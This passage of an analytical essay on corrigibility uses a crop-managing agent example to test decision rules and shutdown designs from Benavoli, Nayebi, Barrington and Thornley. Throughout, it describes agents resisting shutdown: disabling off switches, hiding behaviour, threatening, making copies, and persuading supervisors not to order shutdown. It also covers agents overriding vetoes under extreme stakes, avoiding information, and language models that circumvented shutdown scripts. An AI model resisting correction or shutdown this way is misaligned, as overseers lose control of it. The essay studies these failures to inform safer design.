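- Maximin, like maximising expected choiceworthiness, is Pascalian.
- The trimmed mean resists added theories with a total credence of k or less, but not those with more.
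- No added theories with less than half of the credence can systematically dominate the median.

Maximin is fanatical because it ignores credence, although only pessimistic theories can dominate the choice as a result. If the robot replaces the original deontological theory with an optimistic one that scores the left room at 1,000 and the right room at 2,000, the new theory's scores don't affect maximin's choice. The median has the opposite defect, since a theory with more than half of the credence determines the choice, however much is at stake on the others. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise.

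We can apply these rules to the off-switch game by treating each hypothesis about U as a theory. With 1% trimming, the agent asks about the spray but goes ahead with the irrigation scheme without asking, because trimming removes the danger from its calculation.

The median does worse because it removes all incentive to defer. Deferring to a perfectly rational supervisor is worth U where U is positive and 0 where it is negative. Replacing negative values with zeros doesn't change the order of the hypotheses, so the median value of deferring is the median of U if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This equals the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. If the supervisor errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth 99% of the median when the median is positive, so the agent acts. When the median is negative, deferring is worth 1% of it, which is below 0, so the agent switches off.

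The only exception is an exact tie, where the agent averages the two middle scores. Without the famine hypothesis, the spray would be a tie if the other two hypotheses were equally likely. Adding the famine hypothesis puts slightly more than half of the credence on the plan being good, so the agent sprays without asking. It would do the same if averting the famine were worth only 11. The supervisor still loses her veto, although Szabo and colleagues do not count a theory that merely breaks a tie as fanatical.

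An agent can guard against bad outcomes less drastically than maximin does. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion. Spraying at once is then worth about −5 and deferring about 2.4, so the agent asks. But a large enough gain still makes up for its small weight, as Beckstead and Thomas note of the theory in general. Here the agent stops asking once the stakes reach about 3.7 × 10¹⁴.

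The table shows the best move for both plans under each rule. The rescaling row treats the extreme hypotheses as if they were about values.

| Rule | Spray that might avert a famine | Irrigation that might poison the water |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Act at once | Defer |
| Utility limited to ±1 million | Defer | Defer |
| Equal variance within the decision | Defer | Act at once |
| Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | Defer | Act at once |
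| Trimmed mean, k = 1% | Defer | Act at once |
| Median | Act at once | Act at once |
| Maximin | Switch off | Switch off |
| Risk-weighted, squared probabilities | Defer | Defer |

Three of the rules restore deference in the famine example but remove it in cases where the agent was right to ask. This happens because they reduce the weight of extreme harms as well as extreme gains, and the expected harm gives an agent a reason to ask.

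### The dilemma behind the repairs

A better rule might seem to be only a matter of ingenuity, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of avoiding fanaticism will have unwelcome consequences. Their argument has three premises:

1. For some standard of what counts as a slight fall in probability, a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight fall.
2. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero.
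3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Together, the two premises lead to recklessness, which is nearly equivalent to fanaticism, in the same way as the devil's series of swaps. An agent that rejects the first premise is timid. The second premise is a fact about numbers. The steps can cross a threshold rather than only approach it, because one slight step can land on the threshold and the next can go below it.

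Bounded utility, thresholds, trimming and the median all give up the first premise. Rescaling within single decisions effectively gives up the third, since it can produce circular preferences. The risk-weighted agent keeps all three premises and so remains reckless.

The first premise is hard to give up. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. A new design saves 10,000 people in 99% of activations and 999 in the other 1%. This looks like a clear improvement. A further design raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, but saves nobody in the remaining 1% of activations. A timid agent may have to judge this machine no better than the original, which implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

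For losses, timidity means risking catastrophe to avoid a more probable but much smaller loss. An agent that treats every loss above a million as a loss of a million would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹² to a two-in-a-million chance of losing a million.

Beckstead and Thomas also object that a timid agent's choices can depend on distant events that it cannot affect. For instance, if the crop agent's utility has a limit, whether the harvest is worth saving may depend on how well people live in another galaxy. Jeffrey Russell replied to an earlier version of this argument by proving that separability is inconsistent with fanaticism. In the 2023 version, Beckstead and Thomas say that modest violations of separability might be acceptable and that they object only to dramatic ones. Russell's objection does not affect the raffle argument, which does not use separability.

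Recklessness has its own problems. An infinite payoff is better than any finite one, so a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could either build a lasting utopia or spend the same resources on research into infinite payoffs, which are in fact impossible. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue until they were certain that infinite payoffs were impossible. A supervisor who tried to stop a reckless agent from doing such research would have to convince it that success was strictly impossible.

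Beckstead and Thomas do not reach a verdict. They acknowledge that the intuition against recklessness may be unreliable, because people find enormous payoffs hard to imagine and in real life would suspect a trick. For the design of a correctable agent, timidity about gains seems less bad than recklessness, because people can usually try again after a missed opportunity but may not be able to after the agent overrides them. The same consideration, however, counts against timidity about losses.

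### Agents that avoid information

Replacing expected utility also removes the guarantee, given by Good's theorem, that the agent will want to hear what people think. Neth, drawing on Buchak's work, therefore warns that an agent wary of the worst case may avoid information.

For example, suppose an agent that follows the squared-probability rule thinks a plan has a 96% chance of being worth 10 and a 4% chance of being worth −10. By its rule, acting at once is worth −10 + 0.96² × 20, or about 8.4. Its supervisor would say yes 90% of the time and would then always be right. The rest of the time she would say no, but the plan would still have a 60% chance of being good. After a no, acting would be worth −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8, so the agent would drop the plan. If it listens, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. It acts without listening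 because it foresees that after a no it would drop a plan that is probably good. An agent that maximised expected utility would go ahead even after a no, so it would lose nothing by listening.

A threshold can have the same effect. Suppose the crop agent believes that a spray would do slight harm (a value of −10) unless a certain blight is present, in which case it would avert a famine (a value of 10⁹). The blight has a probability of one in a million, and the threshold is again one in 100,000. The agent could ask the supervisor whether she has seen the blight without losing any value by asking. She will certainly say yes if it is present, and will mistakenly say yes 1% of the time if it is not.

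If the answer were yes, the probability of the blight would rise to about one in 10,000, which is above the threshold, so the agent would spray. But before it asks, the agent ignores the possibility of the blight, so it regards any yes as a false alarm that would lead it to do harm. Under its current rule, asking is worth 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 and not spraying is worth 0, so it does not ask.

An agent that maximised expected utility would value the answer at 9.9. It would expect 990 from spraying without the answer and 1,000 − 0.1 = 999.9 from spraying only after a yes. Letting the supervisor decide doesn't help the threshold agent either. If she would order the spraying whenever she believed she had seen the blight, deferring to her would also be worth −0.1, so the agent would switch itself off. The same threshold that made the agent ask about the first spray therefore makes it reject information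 about a blight that people may have seen.

The same difficulty arises for agents that don't assign exact probabilities. A designer might want an agent to admit that it can't tell whether the probability of a blight is one in a million or one in a billion. But Neth notes that agents that dislike such ambiguity also tend to avoid information. Neth grants that not building these kinds of agents is a reasonable response but considers it a significant drawback, because many people are themselves wary of risk and ambiguity and might want an agent that acts for them to share their attitudes.

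Bounded utility avoids this difficulty because the agent still maximises an expectation, so Good's theorem still applies. Rescaling over all decisions also avoids it if the designer fixes the scales in advance. Neither makes the agent abide by the human's answer. Neth sees a general dilemma for any attempt to prove that an AI system will defer. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions about how the agent reasons, which may not be true of real systems. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little.

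## Deference that does not depend on uncertainty about values

If a designer only limits the weight of extreme stakes, the agent still decides whether obeying is worthwhile, and it will override people if it is confident enough in its plan. A designer could instead try to build an agent that accepts correction however much value it expects its own plan to produce. Such an agent would obey whether it was unsure of people's values, certain of them, or wrong about them.

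The famine example can test such designs too. Even after the supervisor says no, the crop agent expects spraying to be worth about 10.2, because of the remote chance of a gain of 10⁹.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In the shutdown model of Benavoli and colleagues, the human tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. Each of the robot's options combines a task action with a choice to shut down or not. The robot should never block a shutdown that the human has ordered, and never cause one that she hasn't. Its preferences between task actions should be the same whether or not it shuts down, and its preference between shutting down and staying on should be the same whichever task action it takes. This independence implies that an option's value is the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for shutting down or staying on.

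Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can meet the other two requirements for every task only if the value of shutting down depends on the human's order. In their construction, the robot gets a bonus γ for doing as she says:

| Human's order | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | Task value + γ | Task value |
| Shut down | Task value | Task value + γ |

A robot may fail to learn this pattern from examples of people's choices. If the examples leave out what the human had ordered, the robot learns whichever preference is more common in them, so it either always wants to shut down or always wants to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the bonus in and letting the robot learn only the task values. (As Thorstad describes, some language models in shutdown tests circumvented a shutdown script to finish a task, and clearer instructions reduced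 or eliminated this, but such tests do not involve agents that are uncertain about their reward.)

The bonus must be larger than any possible difference in task value. That is hard to guarantee if the robot has many tasks, because a bonus that outweighs one task may not outweigh the next hundred together. An extreme-stakes hypothesis can cause the same problem with a single task. Suppose the supervisor's no counts as an order to shut down, and γ is 1,000. The crop agent obeys at stakes of 10⁹, because spraying would gain it only 10.2, but it diseobeys once the stakes exceed about 5 × 10¹⁰. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every obedient option would then have infinite value, so the robot could not rank a good harvest above a bad one.

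Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's order, and uses task value only to break ties. The famine hypothesis then can't make the robot disobey, even with infinite stakes, because the robot never adds task value to the value of complying.

### The cost of strict priority

The robot in this construction can comply with certainty, but real agents can't, because a radio may fail or a message may arrive garbled. If the agent ranks options by their probability of compliance, even a tiny difference in that probability outranks everything else.

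Suppose the crop agent can listen for orders with one of two receivers. The first misses one order in a billion. The second misses one in 1.1 billion, but uses so much power that the irrigation pumps stop and the harvest fails. The agent chooses the second receiver, even though it reduces the chance of missing an order by less than one in ten billion. The agent is now fanatical about compliance instead of famines. Task value matters only when two actions are exactly tied on compliance, and there may be almost no such ties if every action slightly affects the chance that an order gets through.

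Benavoli and colleagues recognise that other rules have this problem. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown more tractable because the order is fairly clear and its consequences are easier to manage. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. Such preparations make shutdown less harmful, but they don't stop the agent from sacrificing a harvest for a slightly better receiver.

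They would also place "do not kill" at the top of the ranking, along with complying with shutdown. If the two rules share a level, the agent must weigh them against each other, and extreme stakes matter again. A one-in-a-million chance that switching off the dams' controller would drown a million people amounts to one expected death, and the agent might well refuse to shut down in order to avoid it. If compliance ranks strictly higher, the agent shuts down even when it is certain that people will drown.

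Strict priority also gives the agent no reason to avoid influencing the human's order. In the model, the order arrives before the robot acts, but suppose the crop agent could talk its supervisor out of ordering a shutdown. Staying on without the order and shutting down after receiving it would both count as compliance, so the two outcomes would tie on the first comparison. Task value would break the tie, and the famine hypothesis makes staying on look far better, so the agent would have a strong reason to prevent a shutdown order even though it would never disobey one.

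### Five ranked safety values

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi tries to close this gap by ranking several safety values above the task. His assistant plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send messages. It has five utilities, in order of weight:

1. Deference, which is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
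2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises changes to what the assistant and others could still achieve.
5. Task value, which must lie between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these utilities, with weights α₁ to α₅. The first of three conditions on the weights is equivalent to

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

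The left side is what the assistant loses on deference by acting at once instead of waiting. The right side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task. By Theorem 1, every optimal policy under all three conditions waits for approval whenever it can, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. It pursues the task as well as these requirements and minimal impact allow.

The combination that Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum, so it works like the finite bonus γ and depends on the limit B. If B is 1,000 and the task has a weight of 1, the conditions require the weight on deference to be above 4,000. The assistant then loses at least 8,000 by acting without approval. Under the limit, averting a famine counts for at most 1,000, so the assistant waits. If the limit failed and the famine counted in full, the assistant might act without approval at stakes above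 about 8 × 10¹¹.

The problem of the two receivers also arises for low impact. For the ranking to hold exactly, the penalty for even the smallest side effect must exceed the most reward the task can ever give. When the smallest effects are tiny, Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to a multiple of some minimum, so that the penalty for even the slightest effect can outweigh any task reward. Alternatively, he suggests not penalizing effects below a margin, which leaves the agent free to cause small ones.

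A second theorem allows for mistakes in learning the utilities and in planning. It bounds the probability of acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable side effects by the size of these errors, divided by safety margins provided by the weights. If the three margins were 1,000 each and the combined error was 1, the probability would be at most 0.3%. But the error in the learned utility must be small in every possible history, not just on average. An agent that learned task values almost perfectly but overestimated one rare outcome by a factor of a million would not meet this condition.

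The theorem for games with many rounds has a much more restrictive condition. Let γ now stand for the agent's discount factor, which is how much a unit of utility in the next round is worth to it today. Each safety margin must be greater than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always greater than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. Such an agent would value a harvest three rounds away at less than 1/729 of one today. The guarantee over many rounds covers only agents that care very little about the future, and these would be of little use for managing farms.

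Because the first utility rewards waiting regardless of what the human knows, the agent defers even when her veto is uninformative. It waits even if she has never heard of the blight that the spray would stop, so people suffer the full harm of her ignorance. Nayebi proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent. His agent is sure to benefit people on average if the human always stops plans that look worse than being off, and if being off does no harm on average. The second condition fails for the agent that runs the dams, because being off carries a one-in-a-million chance of a flood worth −10⁹, which gives it an expected value of −1,000.

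### Absolute constraints and risky acts

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to treat some acts as forbidden however much good they would do. His main argument is that when a system favors a terrible act, this is strong evidence that its values are flawed. Suppose designers think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they would want their system to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that flawed values would lead it to favor doing so. If they find that it does favor doing so, the odds are about a million to one that its values are flawed. A ban would therefore almost always improve its behavior.

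This argument is convincing, but "almost always" is not enough for a designer who maximises expected value. If the gain were large enough in the one case in a million where the system was right, that designer would leave the act available. An absolute constraint makes sense only if the designer also refuses to base the decision on extreme stakes.

A constraint has the advantage of not changing the agent's beliefs. Barrington warns that if designers instead try to make a capable agent safe by teaching it something false, such as that no outcome could ever be worth a billion, it may find evidence against the falsehood, or keep believing it and draw other false conclusions from it. An agent with a constraint can believe that disobeying would do enormous good and still obey. It may prefer that people not press its shutdown button, but it has duties not to interfere with the button and to comply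 when someone presses it. Barrington accepts that such an agent will look for loopholes, so designers have to specify the duties precisely.

The agent also needs to know how much risk of breaking a duty it may take. Banning every act that carries any risk would allow almost nothing, but banning only those certain to break a duty would allow far too much. Barrington proposes computing the expected size of the violation and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number. The agent picks the option with the smallest rounded violation and breaks ties by expected value. Because he rounds the expected violation rather than the probability, a small risk of killing a billion people still counts.

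Suppose disabling the off switch is a violation of size 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.02. Any chance below 1% of disabling the switch then rounds to zero. This solves the problem of the two receivers, because the tiny difference between them disappears and the agent chooses based on the harvest. But below 1%, extreme stakes have their full effect. The agent may carry out a plan with a 0.9% chance of disabling the switch because the plan also has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a famine.

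It could also take many such risks. After 100 independent risks of 0.9% each, the chance that the switch still works is only about 40%. Barrington suggests finer rounding once an agent has taken some risk, which sets something like a limit on its total risk. An agent with extreme-stakes hypotheses would have a reason to go right up to that limit.

Rounding can also make an agent avoid finding out what its plans would do. Barrington describes a man, Ronnie, who is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at a woman and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next to fire, pulling the trigger would kill her, but not pulling it would let many people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which case he was in, he should not pull the trigger either way. If he doesn't know, he may treat the 1% risk as acceptable, and then he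 should pull it because of the lives at stake.

Barrington considers this reasonable for an agent with duties, because duties sometimes rule out bringing about the best outcome. It is more troubling in an agent that people want to correct. Suppose a plan is worth 1,000 and has a 0.9% chance of disabling the agent's switch. If the agent goes ahead without checking, the risk rounds to zero and it expects 1,000. If it checks first, it will have to drop the plan 0.9% of the time, so it expects 991 and prefers not to check. If the plan were worth a billion, checking would lower the expected value by nine million.

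One way to train such an agent is to punish it for taking too much risk, even when the outcome is good. Barrington also suggests using two modules, one that proposes the most valuable plans and another that vetoes plans with unacceptable risks. The proposing module can act only through the vetoing module, so it would learn not to propose plans that would be rejected. When the stakes are extreme, however, the proposing module would gain a great deal from any dangerous plan that the vetoing module wrongly classified as safe.

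### Why agents care about being shut down

The designs so far let the agent want to stay on but forbid it to act on that desire. An agent that did not care when people shut it down would have no reason to look for loopholes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that show why such an agent is hard to build.

The first theorem, the one Thorstad disputes, implies that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent its shutdown, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Its six conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects.

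The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have one preference or the other. The theorem assumes that preferences are *complete*, which means that the agent is exactly indifferent between two options whenever it prefers neither. If the agent is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in both. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. A designer who made the two lives exactly equal in value would also have to account for every remote possibility. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a famine later would add 1,000 to the value of the long life, and the agent would then prefer it.

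The third theorem shows that, under similar conditions, more patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the next step. Useful agents need some patience, so designers can't rely on this loss to deter them from tampering with the button.

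Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the obvious response, which is to train the agent to dislike tampering, for two reasons. The aversion might not be general enough, because an agent can also avoid shutdown by hiding its behavior, making threats, building a decoy button or creating copies that ignore the real button. It also might not be strong enough, because the agent could find an opportunity so much greater than anything in training that it outweighs the aversion. An extreme-stakes hypothesis describes such an opportunity. Strict priority deals only with the second worry.

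### No preference about when to shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. The agent may have any preferences between lives of the same length, but has none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

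He compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. This lack of preference differs from exact indifference because it survives a small improvement to one option. A large enough improvement would give a person a preference, but the POST-agent has none between a long life and a short one, however large the change. A hypothesis on which a long life is worth 10⁹ or 10¹⁵ therefore can't make the agent prefer the long life.

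An agent rarely knows when people will shut it down, so most of its choices are between uncertain prospects. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose disabling the switch would cost the crop agent 1 unit and raise its chance of a long life from 10% to 90%:

| | Value of a short life | Value of a long life | Chance of a long life |
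|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10⁹ | 10% |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 10⁹ − 1 | 90% |

An ordinary expected-value maximiser would disable the switch and gain about 800 million. The POST-agent ignores the last column. It leaves the switch alone because disabling the switch would make both a short life and a long life worse by 1. It would do the same if it wanted only to make paperclips, which is one of Thornley's examples. He argues that developers could train an agent to satisfy such a simple condition even if they failed to give it good values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

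Thornley's proposal is the most direct answer to the hypothesis that a blight may appear after people have switched the agent off, but it does not make the agent obey a veto on the spray. Spraying need not change how long the agent runs, so the agent compares lives of the same length. Its preferences between such lives are complete, and it gives the famine hypothesis its full weight. It would therefore spray without permission, as before. Threatening to switch it off for spraying would not deter it, because it ignores how its choices affect the chance of shutdown. The proposal concerns only shutdown, which Thornley distinguishes from the broader aim of corrigibility.

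The POST-agent also has no reason to protect the switch. It would disable the switch if doing so gained 1 unit in both a short life and a long one, perhaps because the agent could use the parts. Carey found the same weakness in utility indifference.

### Objections to incomplete preferences

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. He describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button makes the game longer. The agents learned to choose the length of the game almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax dodger forgets that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agents disregard that pressing the button would give them time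 to collect more coins.

The loss has no upper limit. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 1,001, an agent that picks each half the time averages 501, which is 500 fewer than one that always extends the game. The agent also ignores good reasons for staying on just as it ignores far-fetched ones. Even if it were certain that a famine was coming and that only it could help, it would not give up one unit to keep its battery from running out. Thorstad does not claim that these drawbacks are never worth accepting, but he thinks this depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which he considers unproven.

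Another objection is that the agent's preferences might not stay incomplete. *Why Not Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents that must all agree to any change. The subagents can gain by making contracts with one another, and these contracts would complete the preferences of the whole agent. More generally, such an agent would tend to modify itself or commit itself in advance until its preferences were complete. It would then have preferences about when people shut it down, and extreme stakes could influence those preferences.

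A series of trades shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose the crop agent expects a long life with a harvest of 10. It has no preference between this and a particular short life, so it may swap. It also has no preference between that short life and a long life with a harvest of 9, so it may swap again. It would then have exchanged a harvest of 10 for one of 9, although it prefers 10.

Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. After giving up the harvest of 10, it would refuse any later swap that left it with a harvest of 9. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter this way, but he points out that a designer only needs to know that an agent can do it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* likewise rejects a claim by John Wentworth and David Lorell that incomplete preferences make agents follow strategies worse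 than others available to them.

These replies show that an agent could keep its preferences incomplete without being worse off for it, but a plan can itself interfere with shutdown. If the agent has no preference between a plan that leaves the shutdown button alone and one that blocks it, it may pick the blocking plan at random, and sticking to that plan would mean resisting shutdown. Thornley's result rules this out when blocking the button leaves the agent worse off however long it runs, but not when blocking it has no downside.
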